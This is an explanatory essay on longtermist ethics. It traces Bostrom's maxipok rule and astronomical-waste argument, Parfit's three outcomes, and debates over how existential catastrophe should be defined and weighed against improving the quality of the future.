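# Maxipok and trajectory changes: how longtermists came to weigh humanity's survival against the quality of its future

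## Survival and quality as two parts of the future's value

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of what people do now. Longtermists can try to make humanity more likely to survive, or to make the future better if it does. Survival has had most of the attention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this priority as maxipok, the rule of thumb that impartial altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In 2013 Nick Beckstead replied that smaller lasting improvements to the world's path, which he included among "trajectory changes", should be weighed alongside efforts to avoid such a catastrophe.

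The view comes in different strengths. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) give a mild version in *Essays on Longtermism*, on which a good influence on the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger view that nothing about our actions today matters more than their far-future effects. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a century from now. They begin with the possibility that we are early in human history. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years to go, and the Earth could stay habitable for about a billion.

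### Expected value and total welfare

Nobody knows which future will happen, so longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give the example of choosing between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The gamble has an expected value of 100 lives, so the theory favors it, even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody. Many people are reluctant to accept this reasoning when the probabilities are tiny. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

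Calculating expected value requires a measure of value, and total utilitarianism supplies the simplest: the value of an outcome is the sum of welfare over all the lives it contains. The introductory article *Population Ethics* expresses this sum as the number of people multiplied by their average quality of life. A world of 100 people at a welfare level of 10 has the same value as a world of 200 people at level 5, since both contain 1,000 units. Welfare counts the same whether it goes to people who already exist or to new people. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it takes place. Under these assumptions, a long future is valuable provided the lives in it are worth living.

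Many philosophers reject total utilitarianism. The best-known objection is that, for any world of flourishing people, total utilitarians must rank some vastly larger world higher even though every life in it is barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. People who care only about average welfare avoid it, but on their view extra centuries of equally good lives add nothing. Defenders of person-affecting views hold that the welfare in a happy life gives us no reason to create that life, so they find it much harder to count unborn generations among the losses from extinction. The importance of survival therefore depends a good deal on population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. Greaves and MacAskill use total utilitarianism as a working assumption and argue that their case still holds under several departures from it. Bostrom also presents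 his version as the simplest case and does not address the dispute between moral theories.

### The chance of survival times the value of survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other event that permanently and drastically cuts down what humanity could achieve. It need not kill anyone. Write S for the probability that no such catastrophe happens, and F for the expected value of the future if none does. The expected value of the future as a whole then has two terms:

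expected value = S × F + (1 − S) × (expected value after a catastrophe)

If a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing, the second term drops out:

expected value ≈ S × F

The letters stand for Surviving and Flourishing, the names MacAskill (2025) gives to the two factors in the essay series *Better Futures*. The research organisation Forethought published the essays along with a technical appendix, the *Supplement* (2025), which sets out the steps of the derivation. The *Supplement* measures value on a scale from zero, for a future in which life from Earth dies out, to 100%, for a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Survival means that nothing happens by 2100 to fix the future's value within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. The derivation assumes that we cannot now affect the probability of disasters in later centuries, so that probability scales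 the value of every option equally and cannot change their ranking.

Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and the future is worth 50 units on average if we avoid it. The expected value is then 40 units. Raising either the chance by a tenth, to 88%, or the value by a tenth, to 55 units, increases the expected value to 44 units.

| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if we avoid it | Expected value |
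|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Chance up by a tenth | 88% | 50 | 44 |
| Value up by a tenth | 80% | 55 | 44 |
| No risk at all | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Value up by a quarter | 80% | 62.5 | 50 |

Equal proportional gains are worth the same because raising either factor by a tenth raises the product by a tenth. But the probability of survival cannot exceed 100%, so if it starts at 80%, raising it can increase the product by at most a quarter. Raising the future's value from 50 to 62.5 would achieve the same increase. MacAskill makes the point with a lower estimate of the future's value. If we have an 80% chance of survival and can expect only 10% of the best feasible value, then raising that 10% to 12.5% does as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

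"Equal" here means equal in proportion. The result changes if the gains are measured in fixed steps. In the example, one more percentage point of survival adds half a unit of expected value, while one more unit of value adds 0.8. Neither calculation measures how hard the gains are to achieve. Removing a 20% risk or making the whole future a quarter better might take a decade of good policy, or might be impossible.

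The equality also depends on the assumption that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If the world after a catastrophe is instead worth 5 units on average, the expected value at the start is 41. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a tenth then adds 3.6 units, while raising the value of the good case by a tenth still adds 4. The more value that remains after a catastrophe, the less there is to gain by preventing it. A more basic assumption is that F is positive. If the surviving future held more misery than happiness, a higher chance of reaching it would make things worse.

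Sometimes a single choice moves the two factors in opposite directions. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a time when small terrorist groups can build weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. To keep the two effects apart, they split the gain from any action into two parts:

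gain = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (old value) + (new chance) × (change in value)

If the future is worth 50 units, the world government adds half a unit of expected value by lowering the risk of catastrophe and subtracts 2.5 units by lowering the future's quality. The world is safer but 2 units worse off in expectation. An adviser who looked only at the risk of catastrophe would still recommend the world government.

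Writers draw the line between survival and quality in different places. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish extinction from anything that changes the value of a future in which a very large number of beings exist, such as a superintelligent AI system, or a dictator equipped with one, taking lasting control of civilization. By Forethought's definition, such a takeover is a failure to survive if it leaves the future nearly worthless, however many people or machines live on. In a forum exchange with the philosopher Toby Ord, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill objects to this kind of mixing, saying that the term "existential risk" blurs two different ways of affecting the future. He works with a split of Ord's in which the value of the future is its average value over time multiplied by its duration. On that split, a bleak but long-lived world has a quality problem but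 no survival problem. The choice of split matters because a good part of the case for maxipok depends on how much counts as catastrophe.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984) gave the argument for survival its most famous form long before anyone wrote the formula down. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asks which of the two differences is larger. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

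Judged by deaths alone, the step from peace to the 99% war is worse, since it kills ninety-nine times as many people as the step from there to extinction. Parfit gave more weight to the length of the future that could be lost. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. The war would be a terrible episode early in that long history if the surviving 1% rebuilt, whereas extinction would prevent the rest of it from happening. Parfit compared this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed (five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to a little under half a second).

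Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness, and Parfit cites the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought the destruction of mankind the greatest of all conceivable crimes. Other people see little value in a sum of happiness and care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", namely the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They think extinction would be very bad because the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead. One can therefore accept Parfit's ranking without being a total utilitarian. Parfit had particular hopes for progress in secular ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since the 1960s.

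Parfit holds the quality of the surviving future fixed. The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants would have much the same billion years that peace would have brought. In the formula, the chance of a future drops from one to zero at the last step, while its value hardly changes at any step. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, in which nobody dies but some permanent change leaves every later century half as good as it would have been. A total utilitarian must call this far worse than a 99% war followed by full recovery, because it removes half the value of everything that was to come. Believers in the ideal goods have even more reason to care about such a change, since a civilization that lasted a billion years without further science, art or moral progress would give them almost nothing of what they hoped for. Parfit's comparison is strong evidence that the future matters enormously,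 but it leaves open whether we should work on the future's existence or on its quality.

Quality seems to affect how people judge his case. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of it to members of the British public. They lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible, and asked those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order which gap was larger. As Parfit had guessed, only a minority (23%) chose the gap between near-extinction and extinction. The share was 50% among participants who first read a reminder of the long-term consequences, and 77% among those who read that survivors would go on to a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. Both texts drew attention to a long future, so the difference between 50% and 77% probably comes from the promise that it would be very good. The percentages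 were lower in an American sample, but in the same order.

The researchers also tested a small group of people who named existential risk reduction as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the plain version, which did not describe the future, 24 judged the step to extinction the larger one. They may have assumed a good future based on their own beliefs, or they may have thought that the loss of any human future was bad enough, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

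In his paper arguing for reducing existential risk, Bostrom quoted Parfit's comparison at length and remarked that most discussion of such risks had dealt only with extinction. More than a decade later, Forethought still found that even committed longtermists paid much less attention to the quality of the future than to survival. The emphasis may be changing. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a move over the past few years towards dangers that would leave humanity alive, such as an extreme concentration of power. Treating the future's value as the product of survival and quality gives neither factor priority, and both were apparent from the start, so the greater attention to survival needs another explanation.

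## How Bostrom argued from the size of the future to maxipok

Maxipok came partly from an argument that began as a case for settling space quickly. In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom asked what humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so with each year of delay, energy that could have supported worthwhile lives disperses into space, and no later generation can recover it.

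### The cost of a second's delay

The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already estimated this loss in *Forecast for the Next Eon* (2002). From the rate at which entropy increases in the local supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, he calculated a minimum of about 10⁴⁶ potential lives lost per century. Bostrom thought this was too high for a minimum, because no known technology could use all the energy lost this way, so he based his own estimate on numbers of stars and computers.

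He took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. On an estimate by the futurist Robert Bradbury, one star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, which gives:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

If each mind lives for about a century, then a century's delay means losing 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so about 10²⁹ lives are lost per second.

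For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom offered a lower figure, based on ten billion biological people living around each star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives.

A total utilitarian has to count all of these as losses. Bringing settlement forward by one second would then do more good than almost any charity could. This seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, a conclusion Bostrom rejected about a page later.

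### Why safety outweighs speed

Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could hasten or postpone their settlement by a few decades at most, so a delay would remove only a small part of the future. An existential catastrophe would remove nearly all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

His figure is easy to derive. Suppose the resources stay usable for L years and yield value at a steady rate, and that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is P. Some precaution would raise that chance by d but postpone settlement by D years. It is worth taking if

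(P + d) × (L − D) > P × L

which rearranges to

D < d × L ÷ (P + d)

If L is a billion years and d is 1%, the numerator is 10 million years. Since P + d cannot exceed 1, the longest acceptable delay is at least 10 million years, and it is longer if survival is still uncertain with the precaution. For instance, if the precaution raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, a delay of up to 12.3 million years is acceptable.

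The number of lives doesn't affect this calculation because it multiplies both sides equally, so the answer would be the same for a civilization of a few million people. Only the length of the delay relative to the length of the future matters. Ten years is a hundred-millionth of a billion years, so a decade's delay is worth accepting if it reduces risk by about a millionth of a percentage point.

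Bostrom concluded that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", a phrase *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes.

Speed can still matter for safety. Ćirković pointed out that a civilization is more exposed to existential risks while it puts off settling space, and he took this to suggest that his own estimate of the loss from delay was too low. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) favored getting superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology. He also proposed "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In the inequality above, d is the net change in the chance of survival, so if waiting is itself dangerous, the added danger has to be subtracted from d before the 10-million-year figure applies.

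### If only existing people count

Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed relies on counting people who do not exist yet. He ended the 2003 article by considering a person-affecting view, which counts only the harm that extinction does to actual people.

If nobody now alive lives long enough to benefit from the resources of other stars, extinction would take a few decades from each of the about six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He placed such a loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would have to compete with other causes.

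Bostrom then considered the possibility that medicine will halt ageing in time for some living people to share in a spacefaring future. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Existing people would then have an astronomical amount to gain, but only if the technology arrived safely and before they died. A total utilitarian would consider a century's delay trivial, but nearly everyone alive today would die during it, so speed regains much of the importance it had lost.

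Bostrom had already taken this thought further in a footnote to the 2002 paper. If a good future has to include many of the people now living, he wrote, then the deaths of 150,000 people a day are part of a potentially existential disaster that is already under way.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works the person-affecting case out in numbers. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

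(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97%. That is a comparison with never building superintelligence. Waiting for safer methods is usually better than an immediate launch when the risk is that high, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. In his simplest timing model, the risk falls at a steady rate while people go on dying of other causes, and the best wait in years is

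(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, when the risk of killing everyone is still about 19%. Another year of safety work would lower that risk by just under two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and roughly four in five of them would have survived a launch, so the loss balances the gain.

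A total utilitarian would wait millions of years to remove a single point of that 19%. The two calculations use the same facts and differ only in whether the unborn count. Other factors change the date in Bostrom's fuller models. For example, discounting the future often lengthens the wait, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

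The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom has cited, describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Like Parfit's believers in the ideal goods, he does not rest the case for survival on a sum of welfare. Someone who agrees with Adams has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but its strength can't be calculated by multiplying by a number of possible future lives, such as 10²⁹.

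### Tiny reductions of an enormous loss

Bostrom returned to the numbers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. His main comparison this time was between reducing risk and ordinary good works, and here the size of the future does matter. He started with a deliberately low estimate that ignores space and simulated minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, and a life lasts about a century, then

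10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, saves a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation. For his larger estimates, Bostrom assumes that people live on planets throughout the accessible universe, or that minds run on computers powered by its stars. The table converts these estimates to lives of a hundred years.

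| Where future people live | Potential lives | Expected gain from cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives |
| On planets across the accessible universe | 10³² | 10²⁴ lives |
| As simulated minds | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ lives |

Bostrom's further illustration using the last of these estimates contains an arithmetic error. He gave the estimate only a 1% chance of being right and considered reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He put the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his inputs give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰. The printed figure is too small by a factor of ten billion, so the error doesn't weaken his conclusion.

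He then suggested that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. The Earth-only estimate does not support this. On that estimate, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, so matching a billion takes a reduction ten times as large. The stronger claim requires giving some credence to space settlement or simulated minds, and trusting expected value even when probabilities are tiny. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that aggregative theories have unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities.

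These sums also treat each reduction as a cut in total risk over the whole period in which the lives would occur. David Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* objects, according to a summary of the paper, that leading models omit relevant parameters and greatly inflate the value of reducing risk. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the subject typically put existential risk this century at 10–20%. Suppose it is 20% in this and every later century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries on average, or five if all of this century's risk is removed. With a population of a billion, the gain is about a billion lives, compared with the two million billion given by multiplying 20% by 10¹⁶.

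Bostrom has reasons to expect the danger to pass. Once humanity has self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. A technologically mature civilization would also have superintelligent advice and few dangerous inventions left to discover. If he is right, getting through the next few centuries secures most of the future, and multiplying today's risk by the full 10¹⁶ is roughly correct, but if risk stays near its present level, the multiplication is wrong by many orders of magnitude. The case for survival as an overwhelming priority therefore depends at least as much on a forecast of later safety as on how large the future could be.

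### The rule and its hedges

Maxipok is slightly older than the astronomical waste argument. It first appears near the end of the 2002 paper, where Bostrom tells readers to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He based the rule on his judgments that the combined probability of the various existential risks was substantial and that the loss would be enormous. He did not yet rely on the value of reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point. The later version changes "okay" to "OK" and "disaster" to "catastrophe" but is otherwise much the same.

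Bostrom hedged both versions in the same way. He called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, with no absolute validity, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. It applies when people act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He meant it to help altruists set priorities, since he thought they were prone to waste scarce effort on "feel-good projects". At the end of the later paper he made a stronger claim, that reducing existential risk is a dominant priority in many moral theories that add up value. Even there, he said that right decisions reduce to maxipok only "given certain assumptions".

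In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger principle. They take Bostrom to suggest that reducing existential risk should be the "sole priority" of altruists who are impartial between times. One clear counterexample can refute that principle, but a rule of thumb is harder to refute because everybody expects it to fail sometimes. To show that maxipok is a bad rule of thumb, a critic has to show that it misleads people often or with serious consequences, or that another rule they could follow in practice would do better.

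In 2002 Bostrom also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", a description he later dropped. To satisfice is to accept any outcome that is good enough. Under maxipok, an outcome is good enough if it avoids existential catastrophe, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a far better outcome to one that barely meets that standard.

Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Both direct attention to disasters, but they give different advice because some risk of extinction remains whatever we do. Bostrom's example is a change in the physical vacuum, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, that could reach us at any moment and destroy everything. Extinction is therefore the worst case of every available action, and maximin can rank actions only by how pleasant they make the time that is left, which Bostrom joked would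 mean we should all start partying. Under maxipok, a precaution that demands sacrifices is worth taking if it makes extinction less likely.

Bostrom later gave a reason for aiming at a threshold instead of an ideal. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and perhaps cannot yet imagine the best futures. If so, we should try to leave the choice to a later humanity with more knowledge, more power and better judgment, and an existential catastrophe would prevent that. Because these successors must also want to choose well, Bostrom added that our values should not be corrupted in the meantime and should improve if possible. He was therefore already concerned with the quality of the surviving world as well as its existence.

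### What the argument compares

Bostrom ranks reducing existential risk above speeding up progress, because any delay we could prevent is minute compared with the length of the future. He also ranks it above helping people now, because the benefits of doing so are small compared with 10¹⁶ future lives. He suggests that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves.

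The comparison leaves out small but permanent improvements in the quality of life, and neither of these replies works against them. The benefits of such an improvement would last as long as civilization does and reach every future person. On the Earth-only estimate, making every future life 1% better would be worth as much as 10¹⁴ additional lives, which is a million times the gain from cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point. The size of the future is not a reason to prefer reducing risk to making such an improvement, because it increases the value of both. People still have a reason to put safety first if they think such an improvement is impossible, or far harder to bring about than a reduction in risk.

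Bostrom himself came close to this point when he observed that small inefficiencies add up to very large losses over an astronomically long future, and that a temporary dip in welfare might be worth accepting for "a slightly more efficient long-term realization of humanity's potential". But he was comparing lasting quality with short-term welfare, and he never compared it with the risk of catastrophe. Beckstead (2013) made that omission the center of his objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. The objection does not apply to large permanent losses of quality, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already covers them.

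## What the "curtailed potential" clause covers

Maxipok's bearing on the quality of the future depends on which futures count as existential catastrophes even though humanity survives in them.

### The definitions of 2002 and 2012

In 2002 Bostrom called a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would suffer). Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity. "Terminal" covers both death and irreversible damage to the kind of life people hope to live. A Nazi-style empire would be terminal if it lasted forever, but "endurable" if it lasted a decade, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it.

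The 2012 definition has the same two halves, but the first is now the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the second is "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". By premature, Bostrom means before technological maturity, when a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Every civilization will end when the universe runs down, but if ours has realized a good part of its potential by then, he calls the outcome an existential success.

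Bostrom also changed his mind about whether extinction has to be bad to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he treated it as an implicit assumption that being alive is no worse than not existing, and if nonexistence were better, the end of humanity would not be a disaster. In 2012 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value would judge it fairly benign.

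### Two sets of classes

Each paper divides existential risks into four classes. Bostrom took the earlier paper's names for them partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper rather than a bang.

| 2002 class | Example | Nearest 2012 class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang: a fairly sudden disaster ends intelligent life | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that kills everyone | Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity | A huge asteroid hits the Earth |
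| Crunch: human life goes on but never reaches a posthuman stage | Civilization collapses, and the survivors lack the easily mined coal and oil to rebuild it | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology |
| Shriek: a posthuman world realizes an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded human mind takes over and arranges the world to suit itself | Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace people |
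| Whimper: a posthuman civilization gradually loses what we value | Competition drives out play and other unproductive pursuits | Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them | Hostile aliens conquer a flourishing civilization |

Bostrom used "posthuman" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellects and longer lives than ours. The later paper uses technological maturity as the milestone instead. The last row matches only loosely, because Bostrom's 2002 whimpers included both alien conquest and destructive competition among our own descendants. In 2012 he put conquest under subsequent ruination but moved the competition to flawed realization, because a civilization that matures without any way to restrain such competition is doomed to decline from the start.

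In the 2002 paper that introduced maxipok, Bostrom judged a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. But he gave shrieks "substantial probability" and wanted long-term strategists to take the evolutionary whimper seriously. He therefore already saw futures in which humanity survives but still fails as a considerable part of the danger. He gave no figures for the separate classes, but thought it would be misguided to put their total probability below 25%.

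The 2012 paper gives reasons to doubt the stagnation scenarios. A never-ending cycle of collapse and recovery needs a cause strong enough to destroy civilization every time but never strong enough to kill everyone. Over a long enough period, humanity would probably break out of the cycle, either by reaching maturity or by collapsing permanently. Bostrom set subsequent ruination aside for practical purposes, since all we can do about it now is reach maturity in good condition.

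### Dismal flaws and the judgment of value

Bostrom calls a flaw irremediable if nobody could feasibly fix it later, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realized. The unconscious machines in the table might run a rich and capable economy, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Bostrom also includes a future full of minds far less happy than they could have been, and one whose inhabitants are very happy but lack something else crucial to a good world.

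A flawed realization can be a happy future, because it is judged against what could have happened instead, which may be far larger. Suppose humanity stays on Earth and lives out the 10¹⁶ lives of Bostrom's lowest estimate, all of them contented, when settling other planets would have allowed 10³². A total utilitarian who accepts these numbers must say that humanity has realized one part in 10¹⁶ of its potential. If people had the technology to leave and permanently failed to use it, this view would count their history as an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks that extra happy lives add little once there are already many could call the same history a success.

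This is why Bostrom says the last two classes need a value judgment. Whether humanity has died out or ever reached technological maturity is a matter of fact, but whether it has used its maturity well depends on one's values. Some cases are easy to judge, such as a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Others depend on disputed questions in population ethics or on what one thinks of changing human nature. Bostrom suggests that if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilization that left them to suffer might count as a flawed realization.

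Bostrom extends the concept of existential risk to cases where we are certain about the facts but not about values. If a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, we might all agree on a wish and still choose a dismally flawed future that looked ideal. He counts the chance of that mistake as an existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to building the field on such judgments. They argue that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that this rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions most people do not share. The case of permanent stagnation supports their objection. It is defined in purely factual terms, but it is called a catastrophe because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, and many people would be content with a stable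 world that never built that technology. Restricting the concept to extinction would still involve an ethical judgment, since it would imply that a permanent global tyranny belongs in a less serious category, which few people would accept on reflection.

Bostrom's argument for including futures that humanity survives is that persistent inefficiencies add up to an enormous loss. Most of that loss comes late, because a civilization limited by the speed of light would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. We should therefore judge whether a future is flawed by where it is heading, not by its first few million years. The argument explains why lasting flaws matter but not why only dismal ones should count, since a civilization that wasted only 1% of its resources forever would also lose an astronomical amount.

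### How much loss is drastic

Suppose an event permanently removes 5%, 50% or 95% of the value of the best future humanity could attain. The table shows which of these losses count as existential catastrophes at different thresholds.

| Permanent loss | Value left | Only extinction counts | Line at a 90% loss | Line at a 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | OK | OK | OK |
| 50% | 50 | OK | OK | On the line |
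| 95% | 5 | OK | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Losing 95% of the attainable value is drastic in any ordinary sense and losing 5% is not, but losing half is harder to classify. The half that remains is not "a small part" of that value, so the flaw does not seem dismal by Bostrom's standard. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. But the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage that says "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A world with half its potential left does not fit that description either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests a line at 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks a somewhat arbitrary line is appropriate because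 the concept is vague.

In his 2002 account of the evolutionary whimper, Bostrom described minds that spend some of their resources on "hobbies" competing with minds that spend everything on growth. If property rights hold almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own, but their share of total resources shrinks. Bostrom wrote that this would be a whimper if enough potential were lost, but he did not say how much would be enough.

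Maxipok gives no reason to prevent a loss that is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The 5% loss is too small on every reading of the clause, and the 50% loss is too small on most. If the 100 units stand for the 10¹⁶ lives of the Earth-only estimate, these losses are 5 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵ lives.

The line also separates futures of similar value. If a catastrophe means losing at least 90% of a potential 100 units of value, a future worth 11 units is OK and one worth 9 is a catastrophe. Suppose one project raises the chance of getting 11 units instead of 9 by two percentage points, which adds 0.04 units of expected value. Another raises the chance of getting 100 units instead of 11 by fifty percentage points, which adds 44.5. Under Maxipok, the first project is better because only it raises the chance of an OK outcome. Making the line vague would make futures near it harder to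 classify, but it would not solve this problem, because futures worth 20 and 100 units would both still be OK.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi ask why only drastic losses should matter once we count catastrophes that leave humanity alive. They give the example of people dividing up space among groups with different values. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values could make the whole later future slightly better, but it would not reduce existential risk because the change would not be drastic.

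### Potential or expected value

To say what percentage of potential has been lost, we also need a way to measure potential. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) consider a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If we call the takeover an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss turns out not to have been permanent, but if we don't, we exclude just the kind of event that the concept should help us avoid. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

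Greaves reaches a similar view by trying to define "potential". If it means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling doesn't reduce it, because the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. If it means the value we could expect assuming humanity acts as well as possible from now on, the definition excludes many of the scenarios that worry people, such as permanent dictatorship, which are bad because people will not act well. The remaining candidate is ordinary expected value, which would make the term "potential" redundant.

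Suppose the free world has an expected value of 100 units and a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing. A takeover with a 1% chance of escape is a catastrophe that lowers expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later makes escape impossible, expected value falls from 1 to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because it destroys most of the value that was left, even though the loss is only about a hundredth the size of the first.

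The same loss can be small or large depending on the baseline. In MacAskill's earlier illustration, we can expect only 10% of the best feasible value, or 10 units out of 100. An event that reduces this to 5 units destroys 5% of what was attainable and 50% of what we could expect. Measured against the best attainable future, this world was already on course to lose 90% without any disaster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve something extremely good counts as a catastrophe. They prefer to speak of events, and call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

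Greaves uses a simple model to show when the two ideas diverge. In it, humanity ends up with either a great future worth 100 units or a mediocre one worth 10. If each has a 50% chance, the expected value is 55, and settling into the mediocre future would lose 45 of those units, or 82%. If an existential catastrophe is defined as losing more than half of expected value, this counts as one, and preventing it counts as reducing existential risk. If the great future has only a 5% chance, the expected value is 14.5, and settling into the mediocre future would lose only 31%, too little to count. So maxipok, read this way, stops giving a reason to work toward a great future when that future becomes unlikely, even though reaching it would multiply expected value almost sevenfold.

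Expected value also depends on whose probabilities one uses. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced technology has secretly made permanent. The public remains hopeful for years, then learns the truth. If a catastrophe were any event that made people expect a much worse future, this discovery would count as one. Greaves finds it more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. She therefore asks how the future would differ if an event occurred, rather than what we would learn from it.

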